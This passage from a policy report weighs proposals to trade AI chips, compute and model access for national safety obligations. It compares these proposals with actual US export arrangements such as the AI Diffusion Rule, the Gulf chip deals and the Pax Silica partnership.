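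A club could offer a state that has no data centres something useful without giving it the means to build a frontier model. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI's current path could exclude billions of people from its benefits, so there is plenty of unmet need. However, the club would gain rather little safety in return, because such states are not training frontier models. Their membership would help mainly by denying careless developers a place to move to.

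These states could also wait. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that continues, a state outside the club will eventually be able to run most of what members have on ordinary machines. The club could still offer such a state access to frontier models up to a year earlier, the hardware to serve many people at once, and help using both.

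### The goods that states want most

Chips and current frontier models are the benefits most likely to influence a state with serious AI ambitions, but they are also the most useful for building a frontier system. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which strengthens the recipient relative to the supplier. It argues that a state asked to give up something as important as its own advanced AI programme may accept only power-sharing in return. But the supplier has the most to lose from sharing power, especially if the recipient later breaks the agreement.

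Sharing technology could even start a race. Dennis and colleagues cite models by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a lagging state joins a race because shared technology brings it closer to the leader. Suppose racing costs a state $12 billion and winning is worth $100 billion more than losing. With a 10 per cent chance of winning, the state's expected gain is $10 billion, which is less than the cost, so it stays out. If shared chips raise its chance to 20 per cent, the expected gain rises to $20 billion and the state races.

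Sharing the proceeds has the opposite effect. If the leader also promises to share so much of its gains that winning is worth only 50 more than losing, the laggard's expected gain falls back to 10 and it stays out again. Offering chips and money might therefore be safer than offering chips alone. But the laggard has to believe the leader would still pay after winning, when it would no longer need the laggard's cooperation.

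Suppliers can reduce the tension by offering AI services instead of model weights and chips. A ministry can use a model to plan bus routes without holding its weights, and a university can rent compute without importing chips. These services are much less attractive to states that want to build their own AI, whether for independence or military power, than to states that only want to use it. The states that want to build AI are also the ones whose safety obligations matter most.

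### The Open-Weight Paradox

If a club withholds models for safety, outsiders may turn to unsupervised sources, which Gomes calls the Open-Weight Paradox. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so open-weight models are one of their few ways to get AI that they control. If governments restrict those models without offering a supervised alternative, people will use unofficial tools, foreign providers with looser rules, or smuggled hardware. Activity that officials could partly monitor then moves to places where they can see very little, so the restriction may reduce visibility more than it reduces risk.

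Gomes supports this with the smuggling case and evidence of how widely models have spread. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 per cent said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These facts show that restrictions don't completely prevent access, but not that they make the world less safe. The spread of public models has many causes, and an office worker using a banned chatbot is very different from a state building a weapon.

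Whether restricting access to a model raises total risk depends on how many users switch to an unsupervised model and how much riskier they become. Suppose 100 people use a model under supervision, each posing one unit of risk, and each would pose three units without supervision. If a restriction leads 60 of them to stop and 40 to switch, total risk rises from 100 to 120. If only 20 switch and the rest stop, it falls to 60. In this example, the restriction reduces risk only if fewer than one-third of users switch. Nobody has measured the real numbers.

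Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially where capabilities are extreme, and claims only that displacement may offset the gain if there is no supervised alternative. FDD's defence of imperfect controls also applies here, since a delay can be useful even if the restriction eventually fails. In cybersecurity, a lag of six to seven months gives defenders that long to repair weaknesses before anyone can download the same ability for free, though the delay helps much less if they do not make those repairs.

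Gomes also compares published weights to strong encryption software. The United States tried to stop that software from spreading in the 1990s and failed because anyone could copy the code. The comparison is persuasive for models that are already public, but less so for a model whose weights have never left the developer's servers, because outsiders cannot copy those weights unless someone steals or publishes them.

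A conditional club would partly answer the objection. Members would get monitored compute and subsidised access, which Gomes expects to keep more activity where auditors can see it. Gomes would prefer to keep models open and have safeguards in the chips record or limit how people use them, but most existing chips lack such safeguards. States that could not realistically join a club would still face a restriction with no alternative. A state that cannot afford the inspectors or write the required laws would be pushed towards unsupervised models even if it wanted to join, so helping states meet the obligations may do more for safety than tightening restrictions on outsiders.

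None of the six goods does well on all four questions. Remote access to a model that is not on general sale probably comes closest, because the supplier can refuse it to outsiders and withdraw it from members.

| Good | Can suppliers exclude outsiders? | How much do states want it? | Can suppliers revoke it? | Does granting it increase the danger? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced chips | Mostly at frontier scale; smugglers supply smaller amounts | Very much, if they have power, data centres and skilled staff | Hardly, once delivered | Yes, greatly |
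| Rented compute | Partly; outsiders may use intermediaries or Chinese providers | Much, but many fear dependence | Yes | Somewhat; the provider can monitor use |
| Model weights | Only while they stay secret; open-weight models trail by about four months in general and six to seven in cyber | Very much, if they can run the model | No | Yes, greatly for frontier models |
| Remote model access | Yes for models not on general sale; otherwise only with strict checks on users | Much for the newest models, little for older ones | Yes, except for what users have distilled | Somewhat, through misuse and distillation |
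| Safety and security know-how | Poorly, except for early warnings; members seldom gain by withholding it | Moderately | Future help only | Usually little; early warnings can help attackers |
| Money and AI-funded services | Yes | Much in poor states, little in rich ones | Future payments and services only | Little, though cash can buy chips |

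## Proposals that trade AI access for safety obligations

Suppliers may be able to control remote access to unreleased models better than any other good, but the best-known proposals rely mainly on chips or on access to members' markets. Researchers and one company's chief executive have published such proposals since 2023, but no group of states has adopted one. The proposals can be read as draft contracts that cover who the founders are, what members must do, what they gain, what outsiders lose and who decides which countries have complied. Most don't specify the terms that governments would argue about most.

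### Chips and services from the suppliers

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes a commitment for each of three problems: frontier AI might cause a catastrophe, the first countries to develop it might keep most of the gains, and a state that tackles either of these problems while others don't may lose business to them.

- *Safety regulation.* Members make sure that frontier systems on their territory meet common standards, which cover only catastrophic risks. Regulators first test a model for dangerous capabilities. If it has none, the agreement does not apply and each member treats the model as it likes.
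- *Benefit-sharing.* The states that expect to gain most from frontier AI pay for programmes that help other members. Recipients could choose cheaper access to models, help in adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash.
- *Nonproliferation.* Members keep high-risk systems away from non-members. They require developers to protect model weights, and they extend export controls from chips to large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models.

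The founders would be the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe, which by O'Keefe's account contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the AI chip supply chain. The arrangement might begin as little more than a new COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated their export controls during the Cold War. O'Keefe expects the members to want procedures that restrain the most powerful among them. But the powerful members, including the United States, would also work alongside the official inspectors, using their intelligence services, courts and diplomats to catch countries that relax their rules.

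Chips for Peace depends heavily on the third premise, that granting the benefits does not create the danger. O'Keefe wants the benefits to be of little use to a member that defects but generous enough to attract poorer states, partly because China may offer them technology with fewer conditions. He thinks the plan's viability may depend on finding tools that achieve both. He also doubts that anyone yet knows how to monitor and enforce the agreement at an acceptable cost. The plan would work best if private companies built frontier AI and governments regulated them in good faith. A government that builds its own systems or favours a national company may be lenient. He leaves open what the safety standards would contain, how large the benefits would be, who would fund the organisation and whether only democracies could join.

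Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement offers a simpler reward, permission to keep buying advanced chips in large quantities. It needs active participation only from the five governments that control the chip supply chain. Belfield models their promise on Article III of the NPT, which requires members to export nuclear material only under safeguards. He proposes building up to the agreement in four phases.

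1. Manufacturers give every advanced chip a unique identity, and sellers record each transfer in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Suppliers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, so that if one goes missing, the last recorded holder has to answer for it. Auditors make random checks.
3. New chips carry security features. For example, a chip could prove its location by answering a cryptographic challenge, because the answer takes slightly longer to arrive if someone has moved the chip from Europe to China.
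4. Suppliers stop selling large quantities to states that the International AI Agency has not found compliant.

Only the fourth phase gives other states a reason to regulate their AI developers. The first three improve export controls, which help the suppliers but don't reward anyone for being careful. The fourth phase also needs a working agency. Belfield expects that to take time, and notes that the IAEA settled on its model inspection agreement only thirteen years after its founding. He would build the agency from the AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, and the international AI summits that began in 2023.

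The argument depends most on its first premise, that suppliers can withhold the benefits. Belfield assumes that developers will keep needing more computing power to reach the frontier. He says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms weakened that link, or if developers learned to spread a training run over many small sites. He also expects critics to call the agreement unfair, as they do the NPT, because it divides the world into states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not. China might also see it as hostile, though Belfield thinks that would not be entirely fair.

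Ho and colleagues list incentives that a future contract could use, but do not write a complete one. They divide the work between two organisations. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, run jointly by governments and companies, would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them. It is partly modelled on Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts for poorer countries. States could earn access to the Collaborative's technology by agreeing to regulate AI more strictly or to restrict its military use.

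The other incentives on the list are computing resources, money and technical help for states that apply the standards, and restrictions on AI imported from countries the organisation has not certified. Some states may need none of these incentives. Ho and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. They point out that many countries that are not full members follow its rules because they think the rules serve their interests.

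A common supplier might also ease a race between states, because a state that fell behind its rival would have less to fear if a neutral coalition had powerful AI of its own. But the plan has the same problem as O'Keefe's benefit-sharing, and the problem is more severe here. Ho and colleagues doubt that the Collaborative could spread powerful general-purpose systems without spreading dangerous ones. A model that could find and repair weaknesses in a country's power grid could probably also help someone attack it.

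### Entry to members' markets

Certification schemes already exist in other industries. Governments agree on safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which audits how well each country oversees its airlines. ICAO can't ground aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessment of whether a country meets the standards and can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. Governments that want their airlines to fly there therefore have good reason to employ competent inspectors.

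*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the same arrangement for AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. To qualify, a country would need laws that meet the minimum standards and the ability to enforce them. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries. The scheme does not cover AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services.

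In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a certified country has to license three things:

- the development and release of models trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations;
- companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, which may not sell computing power to unlicensed developers.

The first threshold, 10²⁴ operations, is low. By Belfield's figure, OpenAI used 20 times as many to train GPT-4. Trager and colleagues say regulators would have to adjust the threshold over time. A low threshold brings more developers under supervision, but it also makes membership more burdensome for countries whose companies are far from the frontier.

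In the most original part of the scheme, Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. Suppose that refusing goods from an uncertified country costs each member 1 in lost trade. If enforcement is voluntary, every member can save 1 by letting the goods in and leaving enforcement to the others. If certification is worth 5 and depends on enforcement, a member that lets the goods in saves 1 but risks losing 5, so it should enforce the ban as long as it thinks the chance of losing its certificate is above one in five. This reverses the usual free-rider problem, because governments would need to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules rather than to enforce them.

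This works only while members expect each other to enforce the rules, and Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of one important market could set off a cascade of exits. Suppose the members are one large economy with a market worth 4 and five small ones with markets worth 1 each, and a state finds certification worthwhile only if it opens foreign markets worth at least 5. With all six inside, each small state has access to foreign markets worth 8. If the large economy leaves, that falls to 4, and the small states all have reason to leave too. Trager and colleagues think the members might then rely on voluntary enforcement, if the agreement survived at all. They also expect the stricter version to need more political will at the start.

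Trager, Kreps and Harack's short summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggests that a few major players could start the regime. The full report recommends a global summit to settle the structure within six months, while smaller groups of countries explore starting on their own. The threat of a smaller club might persuade more countries to agree to a broad one.

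Members would keep their trade in AI goods and could also get practical help. A small country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies instead of paying to build its own technical agency, although it would still have to punish offenders itself. There is a precedent in aviation, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to Kyrgyzstan to train its staff after an ICAO audit in 2016. Such help makes the second premise easier to meet because it lowers the cost of the obligations instead of raising the reward.

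The evidence from other industries is encouraging but indirect. Trager and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and colleagues which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to produce their intended effects. However, governments may attach trade measures mainly to problems they already take seriously, so the measures may not explain all of the difference. Countries also seem to respond to the FATF's published lists of countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen. An AI certificate could have the same weakness if governments learned to pass the audit without making their developers any safer.

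The fifth premise is the most vulnerable in this design because uncertified countries could respond to the import ban by trading AI products with each other. Trager and colleagues themselves warn that powerful states have less in common on AI than on aviation safety, and that some might use the organisation to learn about rival companies. To limit leaks, national regulators would inspect the companies, and the international organisation would inspect only the regulators. But its experts might still need to know the latest training methods to write good standards, and leading states would sometimes refuse to share them. The organisation's legal form is also undecided. It could belong to the United Nations, stand alone as a non-profit body or be a partnership between governments and companies.

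In a footnote to the plan, Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying chips but probably not sufficient, because exporters also apply political tests. This could matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to join, since its country could pass every audit and still be refused the chips. For such a country, the reliable benefit of joining would be entry to members' markets.

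### Agreements with no reward for joining

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that prioritizes safety obligations. AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and examine every model above it during development. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government responsible would have to pause the work. Accredited private firms could audit the developers' security and management, and cloud companies would report their customers' computing use. Ideally, the treaty would cover military as well as civilian models.

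Here "conditional" means that the pause depends on what the institutes find, not that access to AI depends on good behaviour. Scholefield and colleagues review three possible inducements, a joint research laboratory, benefit-sharing and trade, and consider the last two the most promising. But the treaty's provisions include none of them, and outsiders would lose nothing under its terms. A state would join because it feared unsafe AI and wanted others to stop building it.

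The plan's success depends on the sixth premise, since Scholefield and colleagues say that the United States and China must both take part. An agreement drafted by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the same two countries the central role. If both governments feared a catastrophe enough, they would need no other reward, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. Scholefield and colleagues concede that the public and policymakers may have to see concrete harm first. They therefore want companies to report AI incidents now, so that evidence of harm reaches governments early.

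Certification would also be difficult. An institute may be able to run its most thorough tests only on models from its own country, because those tests need secret information and close access to the model. American officials would then have to accept a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese model, and vice versa. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. They also acknowledge that tests of AI models are immature and can't prove that a model is safe. This is a serious limitation when a failed test would stop a project worth billions of dollars.

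In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that political institutions move far too slowly to keep up with AI. Within four years, he writes, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. According to a critic at the Toda Peace Institute, he proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their regulation, share advanced chips and semiconductor technology with trusted partners, and restrict their adversaries' access. The longer-term aim is for every country to participate. At home, independent testers would examine frontier models before release and block any that failed, much as regulators ground unsafe aircraft.

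Anthropic as a company takes a similar position. It argues that democracies must lead in AI, that they hold a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task is to avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these restrictions because it competes with Chinese developers.

The opening section called sharing chips with trusted partners an alliance benefit. Unless adversaries could earn the chips by adopting safety rules, the coalition would give them no reason to be careful, and its protection against them would depend on keeping them behind. It therefore relies on the first premise even more than Belfield's agreement does, because a rival that builds its own chips escapes the only pressure on it. The Toda Peace Institute's critic finds this the least convincing part of Amodei's essay, because he compares AI to nuclear weapons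 but makes little use of what governments learned from controlling them.

### The terms compared

| Proposal | Founders | Members' main duties | Members receive | Outsiders lose | Who checks | Still to settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | United States and democratic allies | Regulate frontier AI, share benefits, control exports | Chips, AI services, training or cash | Chips, cloud computing and risky models | Central body, other members | Standards, funding, entry for non-democracies |
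| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Five states in the chip supply chain | Regulate frontier AI and track chips | Permission to import advanced chips | Large chip purchases | International AI Agency | Details of inspection; China's place |
| Certification scheme (Trager and colleagues) | A few major players, or a summit | License AI and ban uncertified imports | Trade in AI goods, help with monitoring | Sales to members, perhaps chips | International AI Organization | Legal form, control of the board |
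| Incentives listed by Ho and colleagues | Not fixed | Adopt standards, perhaps accept monitoring | AI access, computing resources, money or advice | Whichever incentives members choose | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Which incentives to use |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Must include the United States and China | Audit models and pause dangerous work | Greater safety | Nothing specified | AI safety institutes, accredited auditors | The threshold and any inducements |
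| Coalition of democracies (Amodei) | Democracies | Coordinate regulation | Chips and semiconductor technology | Access, if they are adversaries | Independent testers, for models | Participation by all countries, a later aim |

### Open or selective membership

Trager et al., O'Keefe and Belfield would admit most states that meet the conditions, while Amodei would start with friendly states. A selective club is quicker to set up. Trager et al. add that aligned states share secrets more readily and are more willing to accept each other's judgement when they can't share them. But a club that writes the rules alone loses legitimacy with other countries, and Ho et al. warn that it may find them harder to recruit later.

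Open membership makes the certifier much more important. Governments already know who their allies are, but they need the certifier to find out whether a rival enforces its AI laws. If the certifier is weak or controlled by one state, an open club will probably behave like a selective one, because its members will fall back on political trust to decide who gets the chips. Seats on the certifier's board are therefore part of the bargain. The IAEA reserves board seats for whichever states are currently most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI, balanced by seats for states without frontier developers.

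Trager and colleagues suggest that the two approaches could be combined, with a minimum standard that applies worldwide and stricter standards that allies hold each other to. A state that distrusts its rivals could then share sensitive methods with a few partners and still want everyone else to meet the minimum standard.

### Chips or finished services

Belfield and Amodei offer chips, whereas most of O'Keefe's menu consists of services, as does the Frontier AI Collaborative's output. Amodei's coalition would go furthest, because it would also share semiconductor technology. That technology is the hardest benefit to make conditional on safety, because a partner that has learned to make chips may never need the supplier again, while buyers have to come back for newer ones.

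O'Keefe's plan could offer both chips and services as rewards. An ambitious state would lose access to chips if it were expelled, while a poorer state would gain services by joining. That seems a better fit than a single reward for everyone, but the two groups would join for different reasons and might want different rules. O'Keefe would give the recipients a large part in writing the benefit-sharing terms, but he does not suggest that they should decide who may buy chips.

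### Import bans or export bans

An export ban needs only the few governments that control the chip supply to cooperate, and it is fairly easy to police because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. An import ban needs large markets to take part, whether or not they have a chip industry. The European Union, India or Brazil could refuse uncertified AI products even though none of them dominates the chip supply, so an import ban gives more states a way to apply pressure.

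An import ban on products made with uncertified AI is also much harder to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell from looking at a car which AI model helped to write its software. Trager and colleagues point to existing methods for recording where wood or digital files come from, but they accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to adapt to it. Finished products also contain parts and code from many countries, so a strict ban could catch companies that didn't know they were using uncertified AI.

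Import and export bans put pressure on different states. If a country's AI companies earn $2 billion a year from members' markets and the safety obligations would cost $3 billion, an import ban alone would not persuade that country to join. It would have even less effect on a government that builds AI for its own army and sells nothing abroad. An export ban would affect both if they need foreign chips, but it would have little effect on a country that makes its own chips or runs its products on models that others have published.

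The import ban in particular risks protectionism, because a government could use safety as an excuse to keep out foreign competitors. An export ban, by contrast, costs the government's own companies sales. Trager and colleagues assume that existing international trade law applies to AI, and they think either kind of ban can comply with it if the ban serves a real safety or security purpose and does not discriminate arbitrarily. An agreed international standard would make compliance easier to argue, because a member could point to a test that its own companies also have to pass.

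## What governments have asked in return for AI chips and partnership

The United States already trades AI chips for concessions, but mostly not the ones in these proposals. Governments have had to accept or refuse its terms, so their choices are useful evidence on the second premise, that a state gains more from access than it gives up by meeting the obligations. The conditions fall into three groups.

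- *Diversion conditions* aim to keep chips, model weights and know-how away from a rival, usually China. A data centre might have to report where each of its chips is.
- *Alignment conditions* ask for political or commercial support. A buyer might have to invest in the United States or drop its Chinese suppliers.
- *Safety conditions* limit dangerous AI development by the buyer itself. Its government might have to make developers test their models before release.

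Some requirements, such as guarding model weights against theft, both keep technology from rivals and serve as safety obligations, because criminals could misuse a stolen model. But accounting for every chip in a data centre does not stop its operator from training a dangerous model that nobody has tested.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set terms for exporting advanced chips to every country in the world. As the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains, the rule divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained cut off. Nearly everyone else belonged to a middle group, with limits that the Carnegie Endowment expresses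 in H100s:

- A company could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.
- Each country could receive 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement with the United States.
- A large cloud company with trusted status could put up to 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country and up to 25 per cent in the whole group. American companies also had to keep most of their advanced chips at home.

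An American cloud company with a million H100s, for example, would have had to keep more than 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 of those in India.

Data-centre operators could exceed the country caps only if they met strict security standards and reported extensively on their operations. Even then, they could not build the largest data centres in much of the world. The rule also covered the weights of models trained in the largest centres. Companies could not store these weights in embargoed countries, and could export them only to organisations headquartered in the favoured allied countries, under strict cybersecurity standards.

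This came closer to a conditional club than anything governments have tried since. The United States controlled a scarce good, offered more of it to states that accepted conditions, and published the quantities. But the conditions were mainly aimed at preventing chip diversion, and a government could have doubled its country's cap without requiring its developers to test any models.

The higher cap would also have appealed to few countries. The Carnegie Endowment notes that most data centres contain far fewer than 50,000 such chips, so most countries would not have reached the first limit before 2027, though India probably would have. An incentive that affects only states with large AI ambitions can still be useful to a safety club, since those states matter most, but it would do little to bring in the rest.

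The rule also stated no way for countries to move from the middle group to the favoured one. The Carnegie Endowment recommended telling governments that they could move up, while keeping the exact requirements vague to preserve American bargaining power. Vague requirements may suit a negotiator who wants whatever each country can offer, but they would work badly for a safety club, because a government is unlikely to pass an unpopular law on AI developers without knowing that the law would be enough to qualify.

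India and Israel complained that the United States had left them out of the favoured group, which also excluded Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, so nobody learned how many governments would have signed an agreement to double their cap.

### The Gulf agreements

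The Carnegie Endowment had warned against replacing the rule with separate deals. It expected dozens of negotiations to overwhelm American officials, who had needed months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Yet within days of the rule's withdrawal, President Trump announced an agreement with the Emirates during a visit to the Gulf.

The agreement included a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In return, the Emirates promised to build, finance or invest in data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. They also promised to bring their national security regulations closer to America's, with strong protections against diversion. The 500,000 advanced chips a year that CNAS reported would be five times the Diffusion Rule's three-year country cap, even for a country with a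 government agreement. The comparison is rough, because newer chips are more powerful and trusted cloud companies could have exceeded the cap.

Approvals lagged behind the headline figure. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a wider AI partnership the same week.

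G42 had already phased out Chinese hardware to reassure American officials and partners. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company also proposed a system that would use cryptographic tracking, instead of periodic audits, to continuously verify the location, control and authorised use of American chips in its data centres.

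These concessions partly support the second premise. A rich state with other places to spend its money changed suppliers, adjusted its regulations and invited scrutiny in order to get chips. But some of the concessions are smaller than they appear. A data centre in Texas may earn a good return for its Emirati investors, and a company that designs its own monitoring system can choose one it finds tolerable. None of the announced terms would stop an Emirati developer from training a dangerous model on chips that had stayed in their approved location.

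### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program, which encourages foreign countries to buy complete AI systems from American suppliers. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data-centre equipment, data systems, models, cybersecurity measures and applications for fields such as healthcare or farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help.

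The order sets no country quotas or chip numbers. Most of its conditions apply to sellers, who must follow American export controls and the government's policies on who may use the technology. One of its stated aims is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, so buyers align themselves with the United States simply by choosing American products. The cybersecurity measures protect the systems a country buys, without limiting what it builds itself.

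A programme like this could weaken a safety club even though its aims don't conflict with safety. If a state can get subsidised American chips and models by placing an order, it has little reason to accept inspectors in exchange for the same goods. The United States is also competing with Chinese suppliers for these customers, and each extra condition makes the American offer less attractive.

### Pax Silica

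Pax Silica is an American-led partnership to secure the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, energy, chips and data centres. The State Department launched it in December 2025. According to VOA (2026), Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed the founding declaration with the United States. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, also lists the United Kingdom as a founder.

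The partnership grew quickly, although an academic in Singapore had told Fortune (2025) that expansion would depend on whether it developed concrete mechanisms such as financing, standards or coordinated purchasing. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined early in 2026. Ten more members signed at a summit in Washington in June, and Mint lists Argentina, Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands among them. The European Commission signed on behalf of the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories.

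The *Pax Silica Declaration* requires very little of its members. They share a vision, encourage joint projects and intend to cooperate more closely. They agree to work together on enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technology, and to respond to unfair trade practices such as dumping. In return, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration contains no quantities, deadlines, inspections or penalties. The closest it comes to a safety condition is a statement that trustworthy AI systems are essential to the members' security.

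There are at least two versions of the text. The one in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* refers to protecting technology from "countries or entities of concern". The copy on the Lithuanian government's website omits that phrase, which would make signing easier for a state that doesn't want to side openly against China. It is unclear which governments signed which version.

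At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. They agreed to cooperate on research and chip supply chains, explore exporting AI systems jointly and expand access to computing power, Middle East AI News reports. They also committed to regulation that favours innovation, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as choosing pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, said in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction.

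This alignment condition is in tension with safety obligations. A government that licensed frontier developers, as Trager and colleagues propose, could argue that good safety rules help the industry grow, but domestic critics could cite the statement as a promise to do the opposite.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine Pax Silica partners signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The nine were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits the signatories to treating the protection of two things as a shared endeavour.

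The first is *sensitive technologies*, including the goods, software and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. A technology qualifies if "hostile actors" who stole or bought it could gain a real military or intelligence edge, or use it to put unfair economic pressure on the signatories. It also qualifies if its unauthorized transfer or misuse could endanger the signatories' economic or national security. The second is *critical infrastructure*, such as ports, power supplies and communications networks.

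The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure supply-chain hubs, and AI security and resilience. According to Mint, which cites the *Financial Times*, members plan a joint list of technologies that need more protection. The list could have practical effects if members based their export controls on it. But the declaration does not require any government to change a law, inspect a data centre or refuse a sale.

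Several European members of Pax Silica were absent from the signing. Three days earlier, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) had reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions and to the term "superintelligence", which the Trump administration now uses in place of AI. They also feared losing some freedom to make their own regulations. Anews reported that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, but whether they did remains unconfirmed.

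The declaration does not mention China, and the State Department said at Pax Silica's launch that it did not intend to isolate any country. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for the Chinese foreign ministry, nonetheless opposed exclusive groupings and called AI "a shared asset of humanity" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

### What members receive and what outsiders lose

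The benefits of belonging to Pax Silica are so far mostly plans. The most developed is Pax Pass, a platform to speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama with advance approval and cargo checks. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that the United States has committed $50 million to it. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, writes that the administration asked Congress for $50 billion, but the smaller figure seems more plausible for a pilot project in one country. Members can also expect a training scheme with Stanford University and an investment fund with partners from Japan, Singapore and the Emirates. The Philippines may get a 40,000-acre industrial park.

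Bean supports the initiative but finds few tangible results, and warns that it will suffer if partners see no clear benefits. He reports criticism that it is non-binding and unfocused and leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico.

Outsiders lose almost nothing under either declaration. The second phase of Pax Pass would include Indonesia, which has not joined, and Bahrain signed the June statement on AI opportunity without being a member. Even China can buy some of the chips. At the briefing that introduced Pax Silica, Helberg defended the administration's approval of certain Nvidia exports to China, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*.

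American export controls determine who may buy advanced chips, and they operate separately from membership in Pax Silica. The Emirates got their chip agreement seven months before Pax Silica existed. On the day of the San Francisco signing, the Commerce Department unilaterally released a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Membership also doesn't guarantee supply. In June, an American order made Anthropic cut off access to two new models for all foreign nationals, including those of partner countries.

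Pax Silica's growth is therefore weak evidence that membership incentives work. As with the Climate Club, governments may have joined because joining required little of them. Some probably hope membership will improve their standing with the American officials who approve chip exports. Better standing could be a real incentive, but a state could earn it through friendship with Washington without making its AI any safer.

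The table sorts the conditions in each arrangement by purpose.

| Arrangement | Preventing diversion | Political or commercial alignment | Limits on dangerous AI development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Import caps, security standards, reporting | Agreements with the United States for higher caps | None on developers, apart from protecting some model weights |
| Gulf agreements | Protections against diversion, security and reporting rules | Investment in American data centres, closer security regulations | None in the announced terms |
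| American AI Exports Program | Export controls and user policies, which bind the sellers | Buying American systems | None, though packages include cybersecurity |
| *Pax Silica Declaration* | Cooperation in enforcing each member's own rules | Preference for trusted suppliers, action on dumping | None; a general reference to trustworthy systems |
| June statement on AI opportunity | Cooperation on trusted chip supply chains | Regulation that favours innovation, possible joint exports | None; it discourages strict regulation |
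| San Francisco Declaration | Shared protection of sensitive technology | Coordination against economic coercion and non-market practices | None; a general reference to misuse |

### Adding safety obligations later

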